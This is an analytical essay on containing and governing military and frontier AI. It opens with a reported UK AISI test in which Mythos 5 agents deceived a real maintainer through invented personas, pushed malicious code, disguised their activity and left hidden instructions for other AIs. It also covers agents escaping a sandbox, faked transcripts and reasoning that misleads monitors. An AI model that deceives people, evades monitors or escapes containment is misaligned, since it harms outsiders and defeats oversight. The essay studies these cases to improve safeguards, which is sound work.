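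In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It used several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When a member of the public challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Other actions included sending harmful files to real people and leaving hidden instructions for other AI systems.

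On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through a network commonly used to hide the source of traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within about an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They also stopped related tests and cut off internal access to the most capable models. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances.

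The activity had begun on 25 July and went unnoticed for about three days, so the agents were out of control for much longer than the hour it took to respond. An hour is a good response time, and the emergency stop worked well once someone knew to use it.

The agents did not breach the barrier between them and AISI's other systems, but AISI had put no comparable barrier between them and everybody else. Outsiders protected themselves by being careful. One maintainer read the code, and another person opened it in an isolated environment. AISI admits that in several cases they only narrowly avoided harm. If reviewers catch nine in ten malicious changes, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

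Mythos 5 took its 17 actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one run in five. That rate is not an estimate of how often the model would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. The runs were also not independent, since some agents left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

### Causes and reforms

AISI found that the agents acted this way to complete the task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, which may have pushed it towards more extreme solutions. But agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told the agents to stay away from real people, because AISI had not thought that models trained to behave well would need such an instruction.

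The most important cause was a decision about risk. AISI had judged the danger of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and it says that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. The judgement may have been right when AISI first made it, because an agent that cannot sustain a deception for an afternoon needs little containment. But AISI had in effect accepted the risk of one configuration and then applied that acceptance to another. The Pentagon's safety engineers face the same problem with retrained software.

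AISI also had a warning, because an earlier test had already combined an impossible task, an open connection and an agent willing to use it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published on 21 July, four days before the activity began, describes that test, which a misconfiguration had made impossible to solve. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed, and AISI strengthened its systems, a sensible repair that protected AISI from the agents but did not protect outsiders.

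The institute has since changed how it tests. It promised finer controls on network access, which all its other evaluations already had, and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and check that the intended solution to a task works. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports a stricter rule, under which future evaluations will have no internet access. The institute is also looking for similar behaviour in its past tests, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

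Real-time monitoring would have changed the three days more than any other reform. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also warned against relying on detection after the event in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. But monitoring is a weaker barrier than having no connection, because someone or something has to recognise the bad action in time.

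### Would an instruction have stopped it?

AISI later tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The team cut off the record of the most serious run just before the agent submitted the malicious code. In long tasks, an agent works from a summary of its work so far. The team edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the agent continue in a simulation with no internet connection.

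With up to 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. After about four edits, it usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 in 25 samples, so an explicit prohibition helps a great deal and omitting one was a mistake. But with so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, which is far too high if the prohibition is the only safeguard. Järviniemi and colleagues note that testers would normally put such a rule in the original instructions, where it might have more effect.

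They then built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, the main explanation in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. For newer Anthropic models, it was mostly the harm or the rules. Practical obstacles are therefore what contain a model like Mythos 5, and testers who remove them for convenience should expect more attacks.

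The team attributes this to "motivated reasoning", in which Mythos 5 reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue with the task. Its mistaken arguments always favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. One was that a file of notes for AI coding tools proved the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because AISI does not know how Anthropic trained the model.

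Bad reasoning of this kind can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate company incident, because the model's reasoning made the action look legitimate. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in the British case immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Both statements may be true, since inventing several people to deceive a stranger is more obviously wrong than attacking a computer during a hacking exercise.

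AISI promised an independent review by METR, a non-profit evaluator. Järviniemi and colleagues report that AISI is giving METR the transcripts and the access it needs, but METR had published no findings by early December 2026. Until it does, the public account of the British incident comes from AISI, which caused it, and Anthropic, which made the model. AISI has been unusually frank, but it chose which questions to investigate.

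### The company incidents

Several AI companies disclosed incidents of their own in 2026. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* stresses that the causes differ. In tests run with Irregular, an outside testing firm, agents were told they had no internet access when they did. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site. A source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* said that testers had wanted internet access for realism but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Two of the organisations that Anthropic was able to reach about its own incidents had not noticed anything until the company told them.

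In an internal OpenAI test, by contrast, agents escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated on site for six days and published its findings on 26 August. According to the summary in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. This is a good reason for outsiders to check the British case too, since AISI reconstructed it largely from transcripts.

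METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. These incidents can't be used to calculate a rate of escape, because they vary too much in seriousness and nobody has counted the runs in which an escape could have happened.

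### Which barriers failed

The escapes look less surprising side by side.

| Case | What failed | Earlier warning | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Nobody replaced a filter (by Alibek's account) | The filter existed to prevent exactly this | People downwind fell ill |
| Pirbright, 2007 | Old drains leaked | The site had known about the drains for years | A farmer's cattle fell ill |
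| CDC anthrax, 2014 | Staff believed live samples were dead | The CDC had sent out live anthrax by mistake in 2006 | A scientist saw growth on old plates |
| EternalBlue, 2017 | The NSA could not keep its tool secret | Insiders had taken NSA secrets before | The thieves published it |
| AISI, July 2026 | Nothing separated the agents from outsiders | An agent had already acted outside a test | General monitoring caught odd traffic |

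For every row in the table, somebody had foreseen that type of failure. The OpenAI escape is the closest to a surprise because the particular flaw was new, but security engineers routinely assume their software contains flaws they have not found. Acting on what people already knew would therefore have helped more than better prediction. For example, the identification system had already failed in the Patriot battery's exercises.

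Physical strength was seldom the problem either. The drains did wear out, but the filter was missing, the anthrax was sent out by arrangement, and the British agents used a connection that their testers had given them. Checking only a barrier's strength would miss the other three failures. It is more useful to ask who is allowed to open the barrier, how anyone would know it was open, and what other barriers would remain.

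In October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for AI tests that answer some of these questions. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists several. Testers should give agents only the access they need, send all network traffic through a monitored gateway that blocks everything not on an approved list, and plant decoys that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds. They should also stop the agents if the monitoring itself fails. Like the weak link in a warhead, this last rule makes the system stop when it loses a safeguard. The agencies define an incident as one in which an agent's uninstructed actions break "explicit or implicit" limits. Including implicit limits matters because AISI had never told its agents not to deceive strangers.

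### Realism against isolation

Researchers often have reasons to weaken containment. Putting the foot-and-mouth laboratory in Kansas brought it close to animal scientists and a veterinary college, but gave up the sea as a barrier. AISI opened its range to the internet because an agent without internet access might seem less capable than one a criminal would use. If a government underestimates what a model can do, it may approve the model's release and expose far more people to risk than a test would.

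AISI presents the July incident partly as the discovery of a behaviour that it exists to uncover before more capable models come into wide use. The discovery was valuable, but AISI had not set out to study how agents treat strangers, and the people the agents deceived had not agreed to take part. The later study with 100 scenarios produced much more evidence about the same behaviour, and it tested eight models instead of mainly one, without using the internet. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves.

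Isolating the study made it safer but its results less certain. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may not carry over to a real network. The low rates of the newer Anthropic models are also uncertain, because those models often suspected that their conduct was being tested. As models get better at recognising a simulation, testers will have to put more work into making one convincing, or they will learn less from it.

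Realistic simulations can also be dangerous, because an agent that spends much of its time in convincing copies of the internet has some reason to think that the next website is a copy too. According to iTnews, Mythos 5 reasoned at one point that GitHub, the real site hosting the project, was probably genuine, but still treated the developers as part of the exercise. So testers can't rely on a model to recognize when its actions have real effects. They can use a realistic copy on a network with no outside connection, or allow limited access to the real internet and forbid anything that changes a system they don't own, but they should not combine a fictional story with a live connection.

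The Pentagon faces the same choice on a larger scale. The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year required it to create a task force on isolated AI environments by 1 April 2026 and to brief Congress by 1 August. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the purpose as experimentation, training and faster adoption, for staff ranging from beginners to experts. The law defines such an environment as "secure" and "isolated", one that people should be able to use "without affecting operational systems".

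That wording protects the Pentagon's own networks, but it is less clear whether it protects anyone else's. AISI's agents targeted outside systems while leaving the institute's other systems alone. The task force should state that "isolated" means isolated from everyone, as a reasonable reader would assume, and say who may grant an exception. Wide access makes this more pressing, because a beginner who is told that an environment is safe to experiment in will not check whether it has a route to the internet.

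Basumallik and colleagues also want the task force to decide how a successful experiment moves from its isolated environment into real operations. They mainly worry that good tools will get stuck in isolation. But the CDC's anthrax got out at this same step, when staff certified a sample as harmless after too short a check and then carried it past every barrier themselves. If an AI tool is let out of a sandbox because it caused no trouble there, there should also be evidence that it had the chance to cause trouble.

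## Who may accept the risk, and who can overrule them?

Before a system leaves testing, someone must decide that its remaining risk is acceptable. For most hazards in American weapons, the risk rating under MIL-STD-882E determines who decides, and a program manager may accept the risk of many of them alone. Autonomous weapons also need approval from top Pentagon officials, unless they are exempt or receive a waiver.

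### How the Pentagon reviews an autonomous weapon

Under Directive 3000.09, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The first review mostly concerns a design and a set of plans, and the second concerns results:

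| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can, with the actual controls and training |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, and someone is watching for changes that could cause failures |
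| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed their review |

None of the criteria contains a number. The Department of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and leaves the reviewers to decide what is acceptable. The under secretary for research is supposed to oversee how minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set, but the directive includes none. Omitting numbers avoids the false precision of a one-in-a-million limit that nobody can verify, but it also leaves outsiders without a fixed standard for checking a decision.

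Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and that target only equipment
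- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The hypothetical airbase gun defends a base and shoots at drones, so it is exempt if an operator supervises it. Supervision means being able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An operator who can stop the gun after one burst meets that definition if the danger is prolonged stray fire, but not if the first burst could bring down a helicopter. The programme must document its reasons for claiming the exemption, but the three senior officials do not have to see them.

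A Patriot battery defending a base from missiles would fit the same exemption, although Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Treating such defences leniently can be justified because people on the base may die if the weapon waits for a person to choose each target. But the exemption is based on the weapon's intended targets, so it doesn't account for the danger of hitting something else by mistake.

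An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. The directive has no test for how much change is too much, so a programme that retrains its model every month has to decide each time whether it needs new reviews. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons.

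In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who sit on the reviews may ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the reviews. The directive's separate rules on testing and legal review still apply. Under the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of granting a waiver, with an unclassified explanation, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out a gap in this rule, which requires no further notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

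The public knows very little about how the reviews work in practice. According to a 2019 report to Congress cited in Lawfare, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, and the Lawfare article found no evidence that this had changed. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service noted that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Perhaps no weapon has needed a review because programmes design their weapons to fit the exemptions, or perhaps the reviews are secret. Congress should know more, because a 2024 law requires annual reports to its defence committees until 2029 on approvals and deployments.

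### An order to rewrite the directive

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed schedule for revision. The new version must be consistent with the memorandum's policy, which calls for faster adoption of AI, "rigorous" testing, and systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

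The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest that outsiders can read. They can't tell whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. An unpublished update is possible, since the memorandum also ordered a classified annex, and the Pentagon has recently changed related doctrine without telling the public. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to inform the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, but doesn't require it to inform anyone else.

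NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision, approved in April, to the related doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. The revision describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, whereas at present a person starts the action. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always "in the loop" for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true, because the new passage concerns the future, but it suggests that a revised directive might also give AI a larger role.

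Trump's memorandum also cancelled a 2024 memorandum by President Biden "and associated guidance". That guidance forbade certain uses of AI, including removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Cancelling it removes one written ban on this use but doesn't authorise it.

### Who controls the off switch?

The memorandum's most contested demand is that agencies ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of a military AI system or "disable or degrade" it. No one may materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

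Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* links the rule on contracts to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them yet. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model in an autonomous weapon.

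Anthropic was refusing a use in advance, which leaves the government free to find another supplier. That is different from switching off a system that soldiers already depend on. There are strong reasons not to let a company disable a weapon remotely. A shutdown during a battle could get people killed and would let the company overrule an elected government, and an enemy might steal access to the switch.

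But the developer may be the first to discover that a model is dangerous, because it sees how the same model behaves for thousands of other customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's switch would prevent an accident that kills 20 people once in 100 years, but that a thief or a contract dispute would trigger the switch in battle once in 200 years, killing 100 people. On average, the switch would save 0.2 lives a year and lose 0.5, so the government should refuse it. If the developer could only warn the ministry, and the ministry acted in time three times out of four, the warnings would save 0.15 lives a year without giving the company any control.

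A contract could therefore require the developer to report dangerous faults at once and the ministry to keep a working switch of its own. The public text of NSPM-11 defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, but it does not require companies to report faults. Nguyen and Horowitz note that the memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command, not with outside regulators. A commander is the right person to decide whether a mission justifies a risk, but during an operation he or she is badly placed to notice that a model has become slightly less reliable since its last update, and has strong reasons to keep using it.

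### The case for speed and the objections

In a January 2026 memo that Basumallik and colleagues quote, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One reason, according to the revised targeting doctrine, is that the speed of future wars and advances by adversaries may force the United States to adopt fully autonomous systems.

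Hegseth applied this view in a memo on drone defences that he signed on 28 September. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need, and the armed services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. Anybody who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the defense secretary's office.

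These rules would apply to a gun like the one at the hypothetical airbase. MIL-STD-882E already requires a signature from whoever accepts a risk, so asking for one from whoever refuses a request seems fair. It also stops officials in cautious bureaucracies from blocking a useful defence by doing nothing. But superiors will examine a refusal immediately, and an approval only if something goes wrong, perhaps years later. A busy official with doubts will therefore usually find it easier to approve.

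Senator Gallego warned Hegseth in a letter of 12 June that a hasty revision of the directive could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He also warned that an adversary could trick an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, in the hope that the country would then close its bases or airspace to US forces. Ordinary safety calculations leave out this danger. Gallego asked for answers to six questions by 26 June, including whether the Pentagon had assessed this threat.

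### What Congress has ordered

In the 2026 defence act, the U.S. Congress created two bodies to oversee military AI. The first is a team for AI model assessment and oversight, led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires the team to develop a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon uses, with rules for performance, testing, documentation and security. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating future models and design a process for approving what models are used for.

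The second is the AI Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) makes it responsible for policy on AI more advanced than any existing system, including artificial general intelligence. The committee must study how commanders would keep oversight of such systems and how people could override them.

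| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | The Pentagon sets up the steering committee |
| 1 June 2026 | The Pentagon sets up the assessment team |
| 31 January 2027 | The committee's report goes to Congress, and its unclassified part to the public |
| 1 June 2027 | The team finishes its assessment framework |
| 31 December 2027 | The committee's mandate ends |
| 1 January 2028 | The Pentagon finishes assessing its major AI systems |
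| 31 December 2030 | The team closes |

The timetable is slow, given that companies release new frontier models many times a year. A model that the Pentagon adopted in January 2026 could be in use for two years before anyone had to assess it under the framework. The definition of a "major" system also leaves out anything with fewer than 500 users a year and anything used only for research or testing. An experimental agent with 40 users and access to secret networks could be more dangerous than a popular writing assistant, yet only the assistant might need an assessment.

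Congress gave neither body the power to stop a system. The committee has no dedicated staff or budget and has to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign, as of the end of June, that the committee existed, although the Pentagon was not required to announce it.

The office that leads the assessment team is already short of people. Its division for responsible AI had filled only three of ten authorised posts as of February, according to an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy were unfinished in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

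The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is too few to give a reliable rate for the whole department. But an autonomous weapon cannot pass its second senior review without monitoring in place, so this uncertainty is worrying for any project that might need that review.

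### The unfinished 2027 act

Both chambers of Congress have drafted rules on autonomous weapons for the 2027 defence act. The Senate committee's draft, the more detailed of the two, would write the directive's review process into law and require systems to let people intervene or take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon would have to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would give analysts the kind of data they lack for estimating risk. The draft still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy.

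Much of the Senate text follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The version from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would require the defense secretary to ensure that personnel "consistently monitor" any AI-enabled autonomous weapon in use. The House draft is looser and would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy. But it would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would close a gap, because software that proposes targets can cause as much harm as software that fires weapons.

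None of this is law yet. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version the same month in protest at the war with Iran. The two sides were still negotiating a final text in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*, and the act remained in dispute in early December. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, so a bill delayed until 2027 would have to pass a Congress they control.

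Even an enacted rule may not bind an unwilling administration. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* argues that Congress cannot directly enforce its requirements and has to rely on funding, investigations and, in the extreme case, impeachment. The Pentagon's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would combine the military's scattered drone programmes and start operating by October 2027, may soon test this. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo setting out the plan, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities" if Congress does not act (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

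### Inspectors from outside the programme

In each of these American arrangements, the people who judge the risk ultimately answer to the defense secretary, who also wants the weapons. Governments have sometimes given the job to more independent people.

Congress set up the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, after years of safety and pollution scandals at nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them. The Board stations inspectors near the main sites and publishes its findings. It can demand documents, summon witnesses and hold public hearings. It makes recommendations to the energy secretary, who must publicly accept or reject them, but it can't order a plant to close.

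That duty to answer in public gives the Board much of its influence. In 2009 it warned that a fire after an earthquake at Los Alamos' plutonium building could expose people outside the site to a radiation dose more than 100 times the Energy Department's guideline. The energy secretary accepted the recommendation, and the laboratory strengthened the building and removed some of the material that could burn. But the Board depends on its inspectors' access, which the department restricted by order in 2018. Congress had to change the law to restore it.

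Britain's Military Aviation Authority, which the government created after the Nimrod disaster, is less independent than the American Board because it belongs to the Ministry of Defence, but it has more power. It writes the rules for military flying, audits the units and companies that must follow them, and can restrict or withdraw the approvals they need.

| Body | Can it inspect? | Can it publish? | Can it stop a system? |
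|---|---|---|---|
| Senior reviewers under Directive 3000.09 | Yes, through the programme's evidence | They have published no decisions | Yes, before development or fielding |
| Pentagon test office | Yes, for programmes it oversees | It withdrew its public reports in 2026 | No, though it approves test plans |
| Government Accountability Office | Yes, with some limits on secret programmes | Yes | No |
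| Nuclear safety board | Yes | Yes, except secret material | No |
| Military Aviation Authority | Yes | Yes, with limits | Yes, by restricting approvals |
| UK AI Security Institute | Only what companies agree to show | Yes, with limits | No |

No body in the table combines full independence with the power to stop a system. One reason is that a government is reluctant to let an outsider ground its air force during a war. The nuclear board is easier to copy because it leaves the decision with the minister but makes ignoring a warning embarrassing. A similar board for military AI would need access to test data, the authority to interview staff, and a right to a written answer. It could report publicly that an unnamed system had failed a test without revealing how to exploit the failure.

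### The gap in Europe and the little known about China

The EU's AI Act, the most detailed AI law of any major government, exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a company operates them. European governments insisted on the exemption because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. If a system also has a civilian use, the Act covers that use. A company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe still has to meet the Act's requirements, even if a defence ministry later connects the model to a weapon. Each country has to write its own rules for the ministry. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI also excludes national defence.

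China has published principles but no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. In a 2021 paper for the United Nations, its government said that weapons should remain under human control. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as those that are lethal, work without human control from start to finish, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn to exceed what people expect of them. The ban would cover only weapons with all five features, so a weapon with an off switch would be exempt. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither side offered a way to verify this.

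The Chinese military adopted new rules for testing equipment in 2022, but outsiders know them mainly from summaries in state media. Some evidence suggests that its experts share Western worries. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown's CSET, read 59 articles by Chinese defence specialists and found many doubts about whether military AI would be reliable and trustworthy enough. The articles don't show who approves a weapon or whether anyone has ever refused one. This lack of evidence doesn't prove that Chinese weapons get less scrutiny than American ones, since the results of American reviews are also secret.

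### Do more safeguards prevent accidents?

Most of the proposals above add a reviewer, a monitor or a committee. The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that this would work for the most dangerous technologies. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that a failure spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. His main example was Three Mile Island.

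Perrow also thought that safety devices add complexity. In 1966 a piece of metal came loose inside the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit and blocked the coolant, causing some of the fuel to melt. Engineers had added that piece late in construction as a safety measure.

The high-reliability school disagrees. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few disasters, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. On the carriers they found constant training, overlapping checks, and crews who deferred to whoever knew most about a problem, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor could halt a landing. In one case, a sailor reported losing a tool on the deck, where an engine might suck it in. Commanders sent airborne aircraft to land elsewhere while the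 crew searched, and the next day they formally praised the sailor.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long list of near misses, although the military's huge resources, strict discipline and record of no accidental war had made this look like a good case for the high-reliability school. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence. The alarm spread to other bases. At one in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong signal, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

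Sagan's best evidence about redundancy is the bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968. The Air Force kept a bomber circling over the base so that, if headquarters lost contact with the warning radar there, the crew could say whether the Soviets had destroyed it. If the burning bomber had crashed into the base, or its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber. It expected the same pattern from an attack, so the backup meant to prevent a false alarm could have caused one.

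Extra checkers can also make each other careless, as Sagan argued in later work. Suppose one inspector working alone catches 90% of dangerous faults. Two equally careful inspectors would catch 99% if they worked independently. But if each relaxes because of the other and catches only 70%, together they catch

1 − 0.3² = 0.91

or 91%, which is hardly better than one. If three inspectors relax to 50% each, they catch 87.5%, which is worse. The Nimrod safety case, which three organisations handled, failed in a similar way.

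The accident record cannot settle the dispute. No accidental nuclear war has happened, which fits the high-reliability school's view, but near misses show how easily one might have, as Sagan argues. La Porte and Rochlin replied to Perrow that they had never claimed organisations could avoid accidents for ever. Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will happen eventually but not how often, so no number of safe years could refute it.

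The two schools agree more than their names suggest about when safety is hardest to achieve. Carrier crews handle aircraft every day, know their equipment well and see the results of their mistakes at once, while nuclear commanders can't learn from practice wars in the same way. Military AI resembles both cases. Agents make frequent small errors that staff could learn from, provided somebody records them and nobody is punished for reporting them. But a model that changes every few months never becomes as familiar as a carrier deck, and two models monitoring each other may have the same flaw. The best extra safeguards are therefore simple ones that fail in a different way from the rest, such as a power cutoff switch that junior staff have a clear right to use.

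### Secrecy, rivalry and unanswered warnings

Secrecy keeps people from learning from accidents. Sagan could write about the near misses of 1962 only after officials declassified the records some 30 years later, when many of the weapons and commanders were gone. Governments have good reason to hide how a weapon fails, because an enemy could exploit the flaw. But secrecy also hides faults from allies, from other branches of the same armed forces, and from engineers who may be repeating the mistake. Classified reports to Congress help only partly, since few members have the time or expertise to read them closely.

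Rivalry discourages governments from taking precautions that would slow them down. The Congressional Research Service reports that officials have said competitors might compel the United States to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Suppose that an extra year of testing would cut the chance of a serious accident with a new weapon from 4% to 2% (these figures are also invented). If two rivals each skip the year for fear that the other will, neither gains a lead, but the chance of at least one accident rises from about 4% to nearly 8%.

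Openness doesn't always stop rivals from taking risks. In a mathematical model of a race to build advanced AI, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that competitors may take more risks when they know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners. But misjudging a rival's progress can also speed up a race. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States sped up its own programme. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviets had only a handful. Rivals probably most need to share evidence about accidents and safeguards, which calms fears without revealing who is ahead.

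Governments may fail to act on even a clear warning about AI because they have not agreed beforehand how to respond. A single ministry could adopt a plan that names the warning sign, the official responsible and the action to take. For example, if an AI agent on a military network hides what it has done, a named officer would disconnect every copy within an hour and tell the other agencies that use it. Without such a plan, the officer has to argue for a disruptive shutdown on incomplete evidence, against colleagues who need the system that day.

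Rivals can make such plans together. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Neither had to reveal how its weapons worked. No comparable agreement covers an autonomous weapon that fires by mistake or an AI agent that escapes into another country's networks, so the affected government would have to guess whether it was under attack.
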